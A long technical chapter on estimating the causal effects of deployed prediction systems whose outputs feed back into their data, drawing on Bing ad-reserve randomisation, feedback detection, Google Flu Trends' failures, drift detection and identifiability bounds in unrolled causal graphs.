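In the graph for a single page, the user's intent $u$ leads to a query $x$. The query and the advertisers' inventory $v$ determine the ads and bids. The query and ads determine the scores $q$, which include the click probabilities and the reserves. The ads, bids and scores determine the layout $s$, and the layout and the user's intent determine the clicks $y$. Engineers wrote most of these functions, but they do not know how intent produces queries and clicks. There is no arrow from the scores to the clicks because users never see the scores.

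Each page of search results affects later pages through three feedback loops. Users who see irrelevant ads learn to ignore ads or switch to other search engines. Advertisers change their bids after seeing what their clicks cost. The clicks become training data for the next click model. In the unrolled graph for one user, the layout and clicks on one page affect the intent behind that user's next query.

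A graph with a copy for every page served would amount to one trial with a single data point. Bottou and colleagues therefore make an isolation assumption, which treats each page's intent and inventory as independent draws from one fixed distribution. This removes the arrows between copies, so each of the millions of pages counts as an independent trial. The assumption is not strictly true, since both users and advertisers worry about their budgets at the end of the month. The researchers build it into their question by asking how the system would have performed with different reserves if users and advertisers had not reacted. They also recommend tracking human ratings of ad relevance and estimates of advertisers' surplus, because a change can raise immediate revenue in ways that annoy users and advertisers.

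Ordinary logs can lead to wrong conclusions even under this assumption. In a sample of 4,000 Bing pages, users clicked on the second ad 7.5% of the time when the model gave the top ad a high click probability, and 6.2% of the time otherwise. Splitting the pages by the model's estimate for the second ad reverses the comparison. The rates were 4.8% and 5.1% where that estimate was low, and 15.6% and 18.1% where it was high. The overall difference probably arose because people who want to buy something click more on ads in every position. Some other unrecorded cause could reverse the conclusion again.

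### Randomising the reserves

To avoid this problem, the researchers multiplied the mainline reserves on each page by a random number $m$. It averaged 1, and about 95% of its values lay between 0.52 and 1.74. Let $p(m)$ be the probability density of the multiplier in the experiment and $p^*(m)$ its density under some other setting, such as reserves that are 10% higher on average. The number of clicks per page under that setting is approximately

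$$\hat Y^*=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,\frac{p^*(m_i)}{p(m_i)}.$$

Pages get more weight if their multipliers would be more common under the other setting. All other factors in the joint distribution, including the unknown way users decide what to click, cancel because the intervention doesn't change them. Positivity holds by design within the range of multipliers that the experiment covers.

The experiment covered 22 million pages over five weeks. Each page view received its multiplier regardless of the user, in keeping with the isolation assumption. To check the estimates from the randomised pages, the researchers lowered the reserves by about 18% on a second, equally large set of pages. The numbers of ads, clicks and dollars there closely matched the estimates. Compared with unmodified pages, the noise caused a small but statistically significant increase in mainline ads and no significant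 change in clicks or revenue.

The 95% confidence intervals have two parts. A few pages with very large weights could dominate the estimate, so the researchers set any weight above a limit to zero. The inner interval covers the possible effect of omitting those pages. For example, if clicks per page lie between 0 and 1 and the remaining pages represent 97% of the other setting's probability, the omitted 3% could add at most 0.03 clicks per page. The outer interval covers ordinary sampling error. More pages narrow the outer interval, but narrowing the inner one usually requires a wider range of multipliers. In the experiment, the inner intervals widened sharply for reserves outside the range that the multipliers had covered. Revenue was the least precise measure because a few competitive queries command high prices.

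The multiplier's logarithm had a standard deviation of $\sigma=0.3$. If the new setting scales the reserves by $\rho$, the mean squared weight is $e^{(\ln\rho)^2/\sigma^2}$. For an 18% cut this is 1.55, so the 22 million pages are equivalent to roughly 14 million unweighted ones. For a 50% cut it is about 208, and they are equivalent to only about 106,000.

The graph shows that users see the layout and not the scores, so two multipliers that produce the same layout must have the same effect on clicks. The researchers therefore weighted each page by the probability of its layout instead of its exact multiplier, which markedly narrowed the inner intervals. They could also use the same records to answer questions that nobody had in mind during the experiment, such as what would happen if the reserves varied with the query.

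But they cannot show how users would react over time, because every user saw a mixture of high and low reserves and no group experienced a lasting change. Reweighting whole histories would not help, for the same reason as with repeated loan decisions. After 50 pages, the average squared weight for an 18% cut would be about 3 billion. To measure users' reactions, the company would have to give each user one multiplier and keep it for weeks. Each user, rather than each page, would then count as one independent trial, so there would be far fewer trials.

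### Advertisers who adjust their bids

For advertisers' slower reactions, Bottou and colleagues propose an equilibrium analysis. They assume that each advertiser $a$ has settled on the bid $b_a$ that maximises the value of its clicks minus their cost. Let $Y_a$ be its expected clicks, $Z_a$ its expected cost and $V_a$ the value it places on a click. At the best bid, a slightly higher bid would bring clicks worth exactly what they cost, so

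$$V_a=\frac{\partial Z_a/\partial b_a}{\partial Y_a/\partial b_a}.$$

If bidding one cent more would bring an advertiser 10 more clicks and cost it \$15 more, a click must be worth \$1.50 to it, which is the extra cost divided by the extra clicks. The paper prints this ratio upside down, but its equilibrium condition gives the version here.

Advertisers expect to pay prices based on the bids they entered, but the search engine can measure these slopes without changing those bids. It can instead multiply the click probability by a random number. Because the rank-score is the product of the bid and the click probability, this changes the layout exactly as multiplying the bid would. The search engine can therefore charge prices as if it had randomised the probability and analyse the data as if it had randomised the bid.

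Now suppose the search engine slightly changes a parameter $\theta$ of its scoring model. Each advertiser's bid must satisfy the same condition afterwards, which gives one linear equation per advertiser. Solving these equations shows how much each bid moves, and the total effect on revenue $R$ is

$$\frac{dR}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial R}{\partial\theta}+\sum_a\frac{\partial R}{\partial b_a}\,\frac{db_a}{d\theta}.$$

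For example, suppose raising reserves by 1% would raise revenue by 0.5% if bids stayed the same. If advertisers respond by cutting bids by 0.4%, and each 1% cut in bids lowers revenue by 0.9%, revenue rises by only 0.14%.

Like solving for a stable point in the loan example, this method avoids unrolling the graph but does not describe the path to the new equilibrium. It applies only to small changes and leaves out advertisers who might start bidding. It also cannot estimate what clicks are worth to advertisers whose ads rarely appear. Accounting for users would require a separate equilibrium condition, based on experiments that measure how ad quality affects their willingness to return. The researchers had not yet fully carried out this extension.

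### Noise in the predictions themselves

The Bing analysis starts from a graph that engineers know well. But in a company where many models feed into one another, there may be no one who knows every route by which a prediction can affect later ones. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, propose a test that does not require this knowledge. In their example, a classifier has learned that news stories get many clicks. The search engine features results that look like news, the featured results get more clicks, and the classifier becomes more confident that they are news.

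They define feedback as a difference between two potential outcomes, the values that a quantity would take under different actions. For item $i$ it is

$$\hat y_{i,t+1}[\hat y_{i,t}]-\hat y_{i,t+1}[\varnothing],$$

where the first term is the next prediction after the model publishes $\hat y_{i,t}$, and the second is what the next prediction would have been if the model had never published anything. Nobody can observe the second term while the model is running, and switching the model off may break other software. Wager and colleagues instead publish $\hat y_{i,t}+\nu_{i,t}$, where $\nu_{i,t}$ is a small random number. If feedback is linear with slope $\beta$, regressing the next prediction on the noise gives

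$$\hat\beta=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat y_{i,t+1},\nu_{i,t})}{\mathrm{Var}(\nu_{i,t})},\qquad \text{standard error}\approx\frac{s}{\sigma_\nu\sqrt n}.$$

Here $\sigma_\nu$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $n$ is the number of items and $s$ is the standard deviation of the next prediction due to all causes other than the noise. Successive predictions are usually similar even without feedback, but the noise is random, so any systematic relationship between it and the next prediction must come from feedback. Adjusting for the current prediction reduces $s$ and makes the estimate more precise.

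The method also works for feedback that is curved or has jumps, as long as the feedback is added to the prediction that would have been made without it. However, the method recovers the shape of the feedback but not its overall level. If publishing predictions raised every later prediction by the same amount, the noise would be unrelated to that increase and the test would miss it.

Wager and colleagues tested the method on about 100,000 historical records from a classifier in use at a search engine. They simulated the noise, and they simulated the feedback with half a dozen rules that raised certain features after a positive prediction. With noise of 0.1 on the log-odds scale, where logistic regression makes its predictions, the method recovered the approximate shape of the feedback over five periods, even though the rules violated the assumption that feedback is additive. The test shows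 that the method can work on realistic data, but it does not measure the search engine's actual feedback.

### What a short experiment can detect

To have an 80% chance of detecting feedback at the usual 5% significance level, $\beta$ must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. The number of items required is therefore

$$n\approx\left(\frac{2.8\,s}{\sigma_\nu\,\beta}\right)^2.$$

With $s=0.5$ and $\sigma_\nu=0.1$, detecting a slope of 0.1 requires about 20,000 items, and detecting a slope of 0.01 requires about 2 million. Halving $\sigma_\nu$ quadruples both numbers.

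Slow feedback can look negligible in such a test, but it is easier to detect if the company keeps each item's noise the same for longer. Suppose that a lasting change in a prediction eventually moves later predictions by half as much, but only 2% of the remaining response occurs each day. After one day, the effect is 0.01 times the change, which takes 2 million items to detect. If the noise stays the same for 30 days, the effect grows to about 0.23 times the change, and about 3,800 items are enough.

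Search advertising has this kind of loop. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) measured how Google users learn to ignore ads after seeing or clicking on poor ones. Their results led Google to halve the number of ads on its mobile search pages. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes how Facebook keeps a holdout group outside all its experiments to measure the experiments' combined long-term effect.

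In a recent trial, Google removed European press articles from the results of 1% of users in eight EU countries and kept the same users in the same group for 78 days (Liu, 2025, *EU 2025 Report on the value of news content*). Google planned to stop once the 28-day trends in search users and advertising revenue were flat. In the last four weeks, search had 0.77% fewer daily users, while its advertising revenue changed by 0.02% (95% confidence interval −0.48% to 0.52%). Discover, Google's personalised feed, had lost 5.47% of its daily users and was still losing them, and a fitted curve levelled off at a loss of 7.3%. Google has a financial interest in these results because it negotiates with publishers over what their news is worth. The other 99% of users kept their usual results during the trial, so we cannot tell from it whether people would switch to a rival if news disappeared from Google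 for everyone.

### Effects that need the whole population

The noise test has a similar limitation. It can detect feedback through people's behaviour towards a particular item, but not feedback through retraining. Random noise added to individual predictions averages out across the training data, so it barely changes the next model, and any change it does cause affects all items alike. The regression compares items that received more noise with items that received less, so it cannot detect a change common to both.

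Comparing two models on separate groups of users does not solve this if both models learn from the same data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) describes a field experiment in which one group's recommender promoted recently published content. The other group's algorithm had not changed, but its users also began to consume more recent content because their recommender was learning from the first group's clicks.

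Sharing data in this way can even make the worse algorithm win the test. Suppose one algorithm always recommends the item with the best record, while another sometimes tries alternatives. On its own, the first may abandon the best item after an unlucky start and never return to it. In a shared test, it learns from the second algorithm's trials without losing performance by making them itself, so it looks better. Once the company gives it to everyone, those trials stop. Li and colleagues prove that a test can reverse the ranking in this way when the worse algorithm explores too little, but not when it explores too much. They suggest gradually giving more users the apparent winner. If overall performance falls as its share grows, the test probably picked the wrong algorithm. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) instead reweights the training data by how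 likely each record is to have come from each group.

In markets, researchers can sometimes calculate the population effect from small individual changes. *Experimenting in Equilibrium* (2019) proposes varying each worker's pay slightly and combining the measured response with a model of how supply and demand determine the chance of getting work. Suppose that 1% higher expected earnings make 2% more drivers available, and that each 1% increase in drivers lowers everyone's chance of a job by 0.5%. A driver who alone gets a 1% raise becomes 2% more likely to work. If everyone gets the raise, the increase $g$ in the number of drivers satisfies $g=2(1-0.5g)$, which gives only 1%. The pay variations can be very small in a large market, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on the market model. *Algometrics* (2026) recommends that studies of financial prediction say whether their claims concern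 small-scale or population-level deployment.

### Cost and consent

Microsoft's experiment slightly changed which ads people saw and had no measurable effect on clicks or revenue. That seems a small disruption in exchange for estimates that can spare the company many separate experiments, each of which takes a couple of months and requires fully implementing the change. But small noise may still have large effects when the system learns from people's responses.

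*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* studies a week-long campaign on a Chinese video platform with over 400 million daily users. For a random 10% of users, the platform slightly raised the ranking of videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. Each of these users received at most one boosted video, but in a sample of 200,000 people, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treated group during the campaign and still 3.6% higher eight weeks after it ended. The recommender seems to have learned that some viewers liked celebrity content and kept showing them related videos. A one-week test would have missed the increase that continued after the campaign.

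General terms of service may be adequate consent for a slightly different ad layout, but they are a weaker basis for an experiment that keeps people awake, even if its designers meant to help them sleep. At a minimum, the company should keep following participants after the noise stops and be ready to reverse what the system has learned from them. Asking for explicit consent would respect people's choices better, but it would also change what the experiment measures, because people who refuse may respond to predictions differently from those who agree. Google's news trial already left out logged-out users who had declined non-essential data processing.

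## Google Flu Trends: mechanisms that change between model versions

The Bing experiment lasted five weeks, so its analysts could reasonably assume that users behaved the same way throughout. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu activity from Google searches, ran from 2008 to 2015. Over those years the flu, people's searches and the search engine all changed, and a model that fitted one period well could be badly wrong in the next.

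### From search counts to flu estimates

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, collects weekly reports from clinics on the share of visits that are for flu-like illness. Its figures come out a week or two late. To get faster estimates, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, searched 50 million common queries for those whose weekly frequencies best matched the CDC's figures. They kept the 45 that scored highest and fitted

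$$\ln\frac{I_t}{1-I_t}=\alpha\,\ln\frac{Q_t}{1-Q_t}+\text{error},$$

where $I_t$ is the share of visits for flu-like illness and $Q_t$ the share of searches that used one of these queries.

In the template, the search counts are $X_t$, the estimate is $\hat Y_t$ and the CDC's figure is $Y_t$. The parameters $\theta_t$ are the choice of queries and the coefficient $\alpha$. The estimate probably had little effect on how many people caught flu, but news reports of a high estimate may have prompted more searches. That effect would be an arrow from $\hat Y_t$ to $X_{t+1}$.

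Choosing among 50 million queries makes chance matches likely. If only one unrelated query in 100,000 fit the CDC's figures well, there would be about 500 of them. Ginsberg and colleagues found that accuracy dropped steeply when they added the 81st query, "oscar nominations", which people search for during the flu season. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) describes the first model as "part flu detector, part winter detector" and notes that its developers had to remove searches about high school basketball by hand.

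### Two failures in opposite directions

Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, compared the estimates with clinical records over ten flu seasons. The table gives their national results for three outbreaks. The last column compares total illness above the usual seasonal baseline.

| Outbreak | Model in use | Peak, CDC | Peak, Google | Google's total as a share of the CDC's |
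|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 (H1N1 pandemic) | Original | 2.7% | 1.5% | 3% |
| Autumn 2009 (H1N1 pandemic) | Updated | 7.7% | 7.1% | 74% |
| Winter 2012–13 | Updated | 6.1% | 10.6% | 268% |

The original model almost entirely missed the first wave of the pandemic. In September 2009, Google replaced it with a model fitted partly to data from that wave. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a paper by Google and CDC staff, describes the change. The new model used about 160 queries, up from about 40, and only 11 queries were in both models. Searches about flu complications, such as bronchitis and pneumonia, fell from 48% of the model's search volume to 17%, while searches about flu symptoms rose from 8% to 69%.

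Cook and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to a change in what people searched for. During the pandemic, search volume for "symptoms of flu" still followed the CDC's figures closely, but search volume for symptoms of bronchitis and pneumonia was too low. They add that people may use different words when ill in summer, and that patients with mild illness saw a doctor more readily in the first weeks, which raised the CDC's figures.

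The updated model then erred in the other direction. According to Lazer and colleagues, its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011, and overshot the 2011–12 season by more than 50%. *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* (2014) reports that the model also placed the 2012–13 peak three weeks late, so in some weeks the gap between estimated and actual flu levels was wider than the difference between their peaks.

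Correlation, the usual check on such a model, would not have caught this error, because doubling every estimate leaves the correlation unchanged. In 2012–13 the estimates still explained 90% of the week-to-week variation in the CDC's figures. Olson and colleagues found the error in the slope, which was 1.91 instead of 1.

Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, take a milder view. They point out that the CDC's first figures for a week are also provisional, and compare both these and Google's estimates with the final figures. Google's mean squared error was 2.5 times that of the CDC's first figures when 2012–13 is excluded, and 33 times in 2012–13 alone. Google revised the model again in August 2013 and August 2014, but the last version was not markedly better than earlier ones. Google closed the service in 2015 without giving a reason. Kandula and Shaman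 argue that critics judged Google Flu Trends as a replacement for clinical reporting, when its developers had meant it as a supplement.

### What changed after 2009

Many people blamed the 2012–13 error on alarming news coverage that led healthy people to search for flu. Lazer and colleagues reply that a single season's panic cannot explain more than two years of overestimates. They also note that the 2009 model had handled earlier scares, including bird flu in 2005–06. This second argument is weak because Google had fitted the model to data from those periods.

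"The Parable of Google Flu" attributes the model's errors to changes in Google's search service. In June 2011, Google announced that it had begun suggesting related searches, so someone who looked up the flu might be offered a search for flu treatments. In February 2012, it announced that searches for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough" would return possible diagnoses, which may have led people to search for how to tell a cold from flu. Searches for flu treatments and for the difference between colds and flu both rose and fell with the model's errors. The same amount of flu could therefore produce more searches than before, causing the model to overestimate flu.

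The timing fits this explanation, since the long run of overestimates began two months after the first announcement. But the evidence is circumstantial. Google never published the model's queries, so Lazer and colleagues had to use a public tool to look for searches that resembled its output. They also could not compare people who saw the new suggestions with people who did not.

### Same arrows, same mechanisms, same data

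The Google Flu Trends case helps to separate three assumptions that researchers call "stationary". Structural stationarity means that the arrows are the same at every step, parameter tying means that the mechanisms are the same, and the usual statistical meaning is that the distribution of the data stays constant over time.

| Assumption | Google Flu Trends, 2009–2013 | Hospital scores that alternate between 0.8 and 0 |
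|---|---|---|
| Same arrows | Roughly | Yes |
| Same mechanisms | No, if Lazer and colleagues are right | Yes |
| Same distribution of data | No | No |

The hospital example has the first two properties but not the third. Doctors respond to a given score, and analysts refit the model, in the same way every year, but the recorded risk alternates between two values. Retraining changes the data because each model differs from the one before. Even in a loop that converges, the distribution changes until the loop reaches its stable point.

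*A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) treats each cycle of sampling, training and prediction as one operation that turns the current distribution of data into the next. In one set of simulations with 2,000 records, this operation was the same at every step. The program repeatedly replaced a recorded outcome with the model's prediction plus noise. The prediction errors shrank towards zero when there was no noise and spread ever wider when the noise was strong. The distribution stayed roughly constant when only a tenth of the replacements used predictions.

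They also propose a way to check whether the operation is constant. If the errors only change in scale, a constant operation multiplies their density at zero by the same factor at each step, so the logarithm of that density follows a straight line. In simulations, the line was straight when the procedure was fixed and the noise was strong, and it was not straight when the procedure changed over time. But most tests with a fixed procedure and no noise gave two straight segments, so a bend in the line doesn't prove that a mechanism has changed.

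Data can also stay constant while mechanisms change. Suppose half as many people catch flu, but each of them is twice as likely to search for it and twice as likely to see a doctor. Google's and the CDC's records would look the same as before.

Parameter tying applies to mechanisms in the causal direction, from flu to searches, but the flu model predicts flu from searches. This matters for the 2009 failure. Suppose flu activity is 4 in winter and 0 in summer, and the volume of some search is twice the flu activity, plus an extra 6 in winter. A model fitted to ordinary years learns from a volume of 14 when flu is at 4 and a volume of 0 when flu is at 0. If a pandemic then brings flu activity of 4 in summer, the volume is only 8 and the model estimates 2.3. This estimate is far too low, even though search volume depends on flu and season exactly as before.

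A model that detects winter rather than flu can therefore fail even if no mechanism changes. This cannot fully explain the 2009 failure, because searches about complications stayed too low into the autumn and winter. The overestimates that began in 2011 are harder to explain this way, since they lasted through two ordinary flu seasons.

Introducing suggested searches may also have added an arrow to the graph, from last week's searches to this week's, because the suggestions usually depend on what other people have searched for.

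### What five refits can show

Like the bank with its chain of twelve models, a company that refits its model once a year for five years sees only five transitions, however many people it scores. Suppose each model is a single number and

$$\theta_{t+1}=a_t+b_t\,\theta_t,$$

where $b_t$ is the strength of the feedback in year $t$. Five refits give five equations with ten unknowns. For each year, any value of $b_t$ fits the record exactly with a suitable $a_t$, because the company has seen that year's mechanism only once.

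Parameter tying reduces the unknowns to two, $a$ and $b$, but the estimate of $b$ is still poor. By the formula from the section on income scores, its standard error after five refits is about 0.39 if the true $b$ is 0.5. A 95% interval would run from roughly −0.26 to 1.26, so the company could not tell whether the loop settles down or diverges. Google Flu Trends had only four American models, with three transitions between them. The retraining rule also changed in 2009, when Google began to allow less common queries.

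Tying matters less for estimating how a prediction affects individuals, because a single step may contain thousands of people. An analyst can estimate those effects separately for each step if positivity holds. But a forecast for next year always needs an assumption about how next year's mechanism relates to earlier ones, since nobody has observed it. With tying, an analyst can unroll the graph to any horizon without adding parameters. The convergence results for hospital scores depend on tying, and pooling successive versions of a bank's model gave an estimate with the wrong sign when the tying assumption failed.

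### Letting the mechanisms change

One alternative is to assume that mechanisms stay constant between a few change points. Joshua Robinson and Alexander Hartemink (2010) developed this idea for dynamic Bayesian networks. Their non-stationary version divides a series into periods and lets the arrows differ between them, so it relaxes structural stationarity as well. It covers cases where the analyst knows the dates of the changes, only their number, or neither. It favours explanations with few changes to avoid finding one in every random fluctuation.

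Each period must contain enough steps to estimate its own mechanisms. With five refits and one change point, the best split leaves two transitions on one side and three on the other. Two transitions determine $a$ and $b$ exactly, leaving no data to check the fit. The problem is harder if the dates of the changes are unknown. Two change points can be placed in a series of 108 weeks in 5,671 ways, and some of them will fit well by chance. A series with frequent changes may have no usable periods. Google reported 86 changes to its search service in June and July 2012, or about ten for every weekly flu estimate.

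If many small changes accumulate, it may be better to let the parameters vary slowly. The simplest version estimates them from a window of the latest $w$ steps. A longer window averages out more noise but includes more outdated data. If each step's estimate has a standard deviation of $s$ and the parameter moves by $v$ per step, the mean squared error is roughly $s^2/w+v^2w^2/4$, which is smallest at

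$$w=\left(\frac{2s^2}{v^2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

With $s=0.2$ and $v=0.01$, the best window is about nine steps. If the parameter moves by 0.1 per step, which is more likely when a step is a year, the best window is only two steps, which averages out little noise. The method therefore works best when outcomes arrive often and with little delay.

The CDC's weekly figures made it possible to correct Google's estimates regularly. Lazer and colleagues combined the estimates with the CDC's earlier figures and Google's recent errors, which cut the average error from 0.486 to 0.232 percentage points. Using the CDC's earlier figures without Google's estimates gave an average error of 0.311. Kandula and Shaman refitted a correction every week, using the latest weeks of data from both sources, and reduced the mean squared error for 2012–13 from 5.75 to 0.62. Neither method required knowing why the searches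 had changed. A bank that waits 18 months to learn who has defaulted could not correct its model this way.

A third approach adds a node $C_t$ for the changing context, with arrows into the mechanisms it affects. For flu searches, $C_t$ could include the season, the strain of flu, the amount of news coverage and the version of the search page. The distribution of searches given both flu and context may then be constant, even if the distribution given flu alone is not. In the summer pandemic example, including the season would have corrected the estimate.

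This approach requires a record of the context, and it requires contexts to recur. News scares recur, so an analyst can learn their effect from earlier ones. But a redesigned search page does not usually return to its old form, and a context that occurs only once is no different from a change point. Google could have solved this problem by keeping the old page for a random group of users. Both contexts would then have occurred in the same week, with the same level of flu, and the difference in searches between the two groups would have measured the effect of the redesign.

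### Telling the model's own effect from other changes

None of these methods shows whether a change in the data came from the model. Xie and colleagues discuss this problem for time series that react to forecasts. For example, an electricity company may forecast high evening demand and raise its price for those hours, which leads people to run their washing machines later. The forecast has then lowered demand in the evening and raised it late at night, and a model that includes only the immediate effect would treat the late-night rise as a natural pattern.

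Their paper proposes a research agenda, reports no experiments, and lists three open problems. Researchers need a minimal logging standard that also covers context, such as decisions where staff overrode the system. They also need methods to estimate effects that spread over later steps, and benchmarks that distinguish a good forecast from one that brought about its own outcome. A complete log would supply the dates for change points and the values of $C_t$, but as in the hospital case, isolating the model's effect takes further assumptions or deliberate variation in what the system does.

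*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2025) describes CheckerBoard, a detector that deliberately varies predictions to distinguish performative drift, a change in the data that predictions cause, from intrinsic drift, which has other causes. The detector divides the values of a feature into bands and predicts the same label for every case in a band, regardless of the truth. After a fixed number of cases, called a trial, it swaps the labels. If predictions attract more cases of the same kind, a class should become more common while its cases get the label that triggers the feedback, and this growth should stop or reverse after the swap. There is no reason to expect intrinsic drift to follow the swaps.

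The detector measures how much each class's frequency changes between the first and last 100 cases of a trial, then compares the changes under correct labels with those under incorrect ones. The standard simulation had 100,000 cases, trials of 1,000 cases and two classes that both became more common when the detector labelled them correctly. Longer trials made detection more likely because the feedback had more time to build up.

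The detector raised a false alarm in 0% to 20% of runs without feedback, depending on the settings. Gower-Winter and colleagues consider this low, but they tested each class at a significance level of 1%, which should produce false alarms in no more than about 2% of runs. An alarm is therefore weaker evidence of feedback than the significance level suggests.

In the simulations, sudden intrinsic drift did little harm unless it happened more than once per trial. Gradual drift also had little effect, but a group of cases that happens to move from one band to another during a trial can cause a false alarm or hide real feedback.

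ADWIN, a standard drift detector that monitors the features, detected all but the weakest feedback when paired with a simple threshold model, and did better than CheckerBoard. But it cannot tell performative drift from intrinsic drift. DDM, another standard detector, monitors the model's error rate and detected nothing, because this kind of feedback does not make the predictions less accurate.

The detector works best while the population is still changing in response to the model. Detection became noticeably worse even when the threshold model handled only a quarter of the cases, because that model soon brought the population to a stable state in which feedback continued but the data no longer changed. A company that tests for performative drift years after deployment may therefore find none and wrongly conclude that its model has no influence.

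Gower-Winter and colleagues had no real data with known feedback, so they added simulated feedback to three public data sets. Their method detected it almost perfectly in the water quality and loan approval data, except when the feedback was weakest. It failed on the credit card data, where only 0.172% of cases were fraudulent. The method also requires making deliberate mistakes, which a hospital could rarely justify.

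A test of whether published estimates affect later searches would have been a poor fit for Google Flu Trends. Seven years of weekly national estimates come to only about 360 cases, and a public health service cannot publish false estimates to see how people react. The test would also have addressed only one possible cause. If Lazer and colleagues are right, the main cause was a redesign of the search page by other teams at the same company, which the test would not have detected.

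## What the unrolled graph costs: deciding what can be estimated, and computing it

Researchers studying why Google Flu Trends failed had years of weekly estimates, but more of the same data might not have helped. The graph determines whether more data can answer a causal question, and an algorithm can check this before anyone collects the data. The check is harder for an unrolled graph, because hidden causes can link one step to the next and the steps reach back indefinitely.

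### An obstruction that lies before the intervention

Jahn and colleagues give an example with three variables that recur at every step. The effect of one variable at step 1 on another at step 2 is not identifiable, but it appears identifiable in a graph that starts at step 1. That graph omits a variable at step 0 that is part of the obstruction.

A retraining loop can have the same fault. Suppose that each quarter a bank records the volume of applications $D_t$, the looseness of its lending model $\theta_t$, and the default rate $Y_t$ on loans made under that model. It refits the model to the previous quarter's data, so the graph contains the arrows $D_0\to\theta_1\to Y_1$. Two causes are missing from the records. An economic shock in quarter 0 reduces applications that quarter and raises defaults in quarter 1. A growth target leads managers to advertise more in quarter 0, which increases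 applications, and to loosen the refitted model by hand in quarter 1.

An analyst who draws only quarter 1 sees a single arrow from the model to defaults, and would simply compare default rates under looser and stricter models. To see what goes wrong, let the target $G$ and the shock $E$ be independent, each with variance 1, and measure everything from its usual level:

$$D_0=G-E,\qquad \theta_1=D_0+G,\qquad Y_1=E.$$

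Here the model has no effect on defaults. The simple comparison gives a slope of −0.2, because a bad economy makes the model stricter and also raises defaults. Comparing only quarters with the same volume of applications gives a slope of +1. If applications are equal, a quarter with a higher growth target must have had a worse economy to offset it, so looser models coincide with a worse economy.

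No other calculation on these records would help. Suppose that the bank's refit ignores applications and that looser lending really does lower defaults by 0.2 per unit:

$$\theta_1=G',\qquad D_0=0.6\,G'-0.5\,E',\qquad Y_1=-0.2\,\theta_1+E'.$$

If $G'$ has variance 5, $E'$ has variance 0.8 and all the shocks follow normal distributions, the two banks have identical records.

The bank can tell these cases apart because it has the retraining code. In the first case, subtracting the code's output from the deployed model leaves the managers' adjustment, $\theta_1-D_0=G$. That adjustment is unrelated to the economy, so the bank can use it as a natural experiment, and it finds that the adjustment has no effect on defaults. This method fails if managers also react to the economy, and an outside auditor without the code cannot try it.

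### Hedges and the identification algorithm

Such an obstruction is called a hedge. A cluster is a set of variables that are all connected by chains of hidden common causes. A hedge consists of two clusters, one inside the other, where only the larger contains the intervened variable. The arrows in both clusters lead to the same final variables, which affect the outcome by a route that avoids the intervened variable. For the bank, the larger cluster is $D_0$, $\theta_1$ and $Y_1$, and the smaller one is $Y_1$ alone. Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl proved that an effect is unidentifiable exactly when a hedge exists.

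The identification algorithm, usually called ID, searches for one. Kivva, Mokhtarian and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem*, present a version with three stages:

1. Set aside the intervened variables, and keep only the outcome and the variables that still affect it.
2. Split these into clusters. The effect is then a sum over products that have one factor per cluster.
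3. For each cluster, start from all the recorded variables and shrink the set. Alternately discard variables that do not affect the cluster and variables that hidden causes do not connect to it. If only the cluster remains, the records determine its factor. If the shrinking stops earlier, the effect is not identifiable.

For the bank, stage 3 starts with the set $\{D_0, \theta_1, Y_1\}$ and must reduce it to $Y_1$. $D_0$ and $\theta_1$ both affect $Y_1$, and hidden causes connect all three, so the algorithm can't discard either variable. If the analyst leaves quarter 0 out of the graph, hidden causes no longer connect $\theta_1$ to $Y_1$, so the algorithm discards $\theta_1$ and wrongly reports success.

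The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the graph, but the graph may be very long. Time steps after the outcome can be removed because later events do not affect it, but earlier ones are harder to remove. Jahn and colleagues give the example of a climate model, where checking an effect between two present-day variables would seem to require a graph covering the Earth's entire history.

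### A bound that is finite and enormous

Their theorem shows that a fixed number of steps is always enough. Let $w$ be the number of variables per step and $L$ the longest time gap that any arrow or hidden common cause spans, and let

$$C=L\cdot 2^{Lw}\cdot(Lw+1)^{2Lw+2}.$$

To decide whether an effect is identifiable, an analyst needs the graph only from $C$ steps before the intervention up to the outcome. The theorem also implies that if an effect is unidentifiable at some delay, however long, it is unidentifiable at some delay of at most $C$ steps, so checking delays from 0 to $C-1$ is enough to settle the question for all delays.

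With three variables and a longest gap of one step, $C$ is 524,288 steps, or 131,072 years for a bank that refits every quarter. With the six variables of the deployment template, $C$ is about 43 trillion steps.

The number is an upper limit on how many different descriptions a hedge can have at one step. Each description records how earlier steps connect the variables within each of the hedge's two clusters, and which variables affect the outcome. With three variables, there are at most 256 patterns of connection for each cluster and 8 possible sets of variables that affect the outcome, which gives $256\times256\times8=524{,}288$ descriptions. A hedge that spans more steps than this must repeat a description. Because the same arrows recur at every step, the analyst can cut out the steps between the two occurrences and join the ends to get a shorter hedge.

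The true requirement may be far smaller. Jahn and colleagues could construct only graphs in which it grows in proportion to $w$, and they suspect that proportional growth is closer to the truth. In one of these graphs, which has 31 variables per step, the effect of one variable is identifiable on every variable up to 9 steps later, but not on a particular variable 29 steps later. The obstruction has three final variables that form a hedge only if all three affect the outcome, and their influence takes many steps to reach it.

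Checking only short delays can therefore mislead. Many effects are identifiable at short delays only because they are zero, as when defaults take 18 months to appear in a bank's records. A bank that checks its graph for four quarters and finds every effect identifiable still knows little about whether effects in year three are identifiable.

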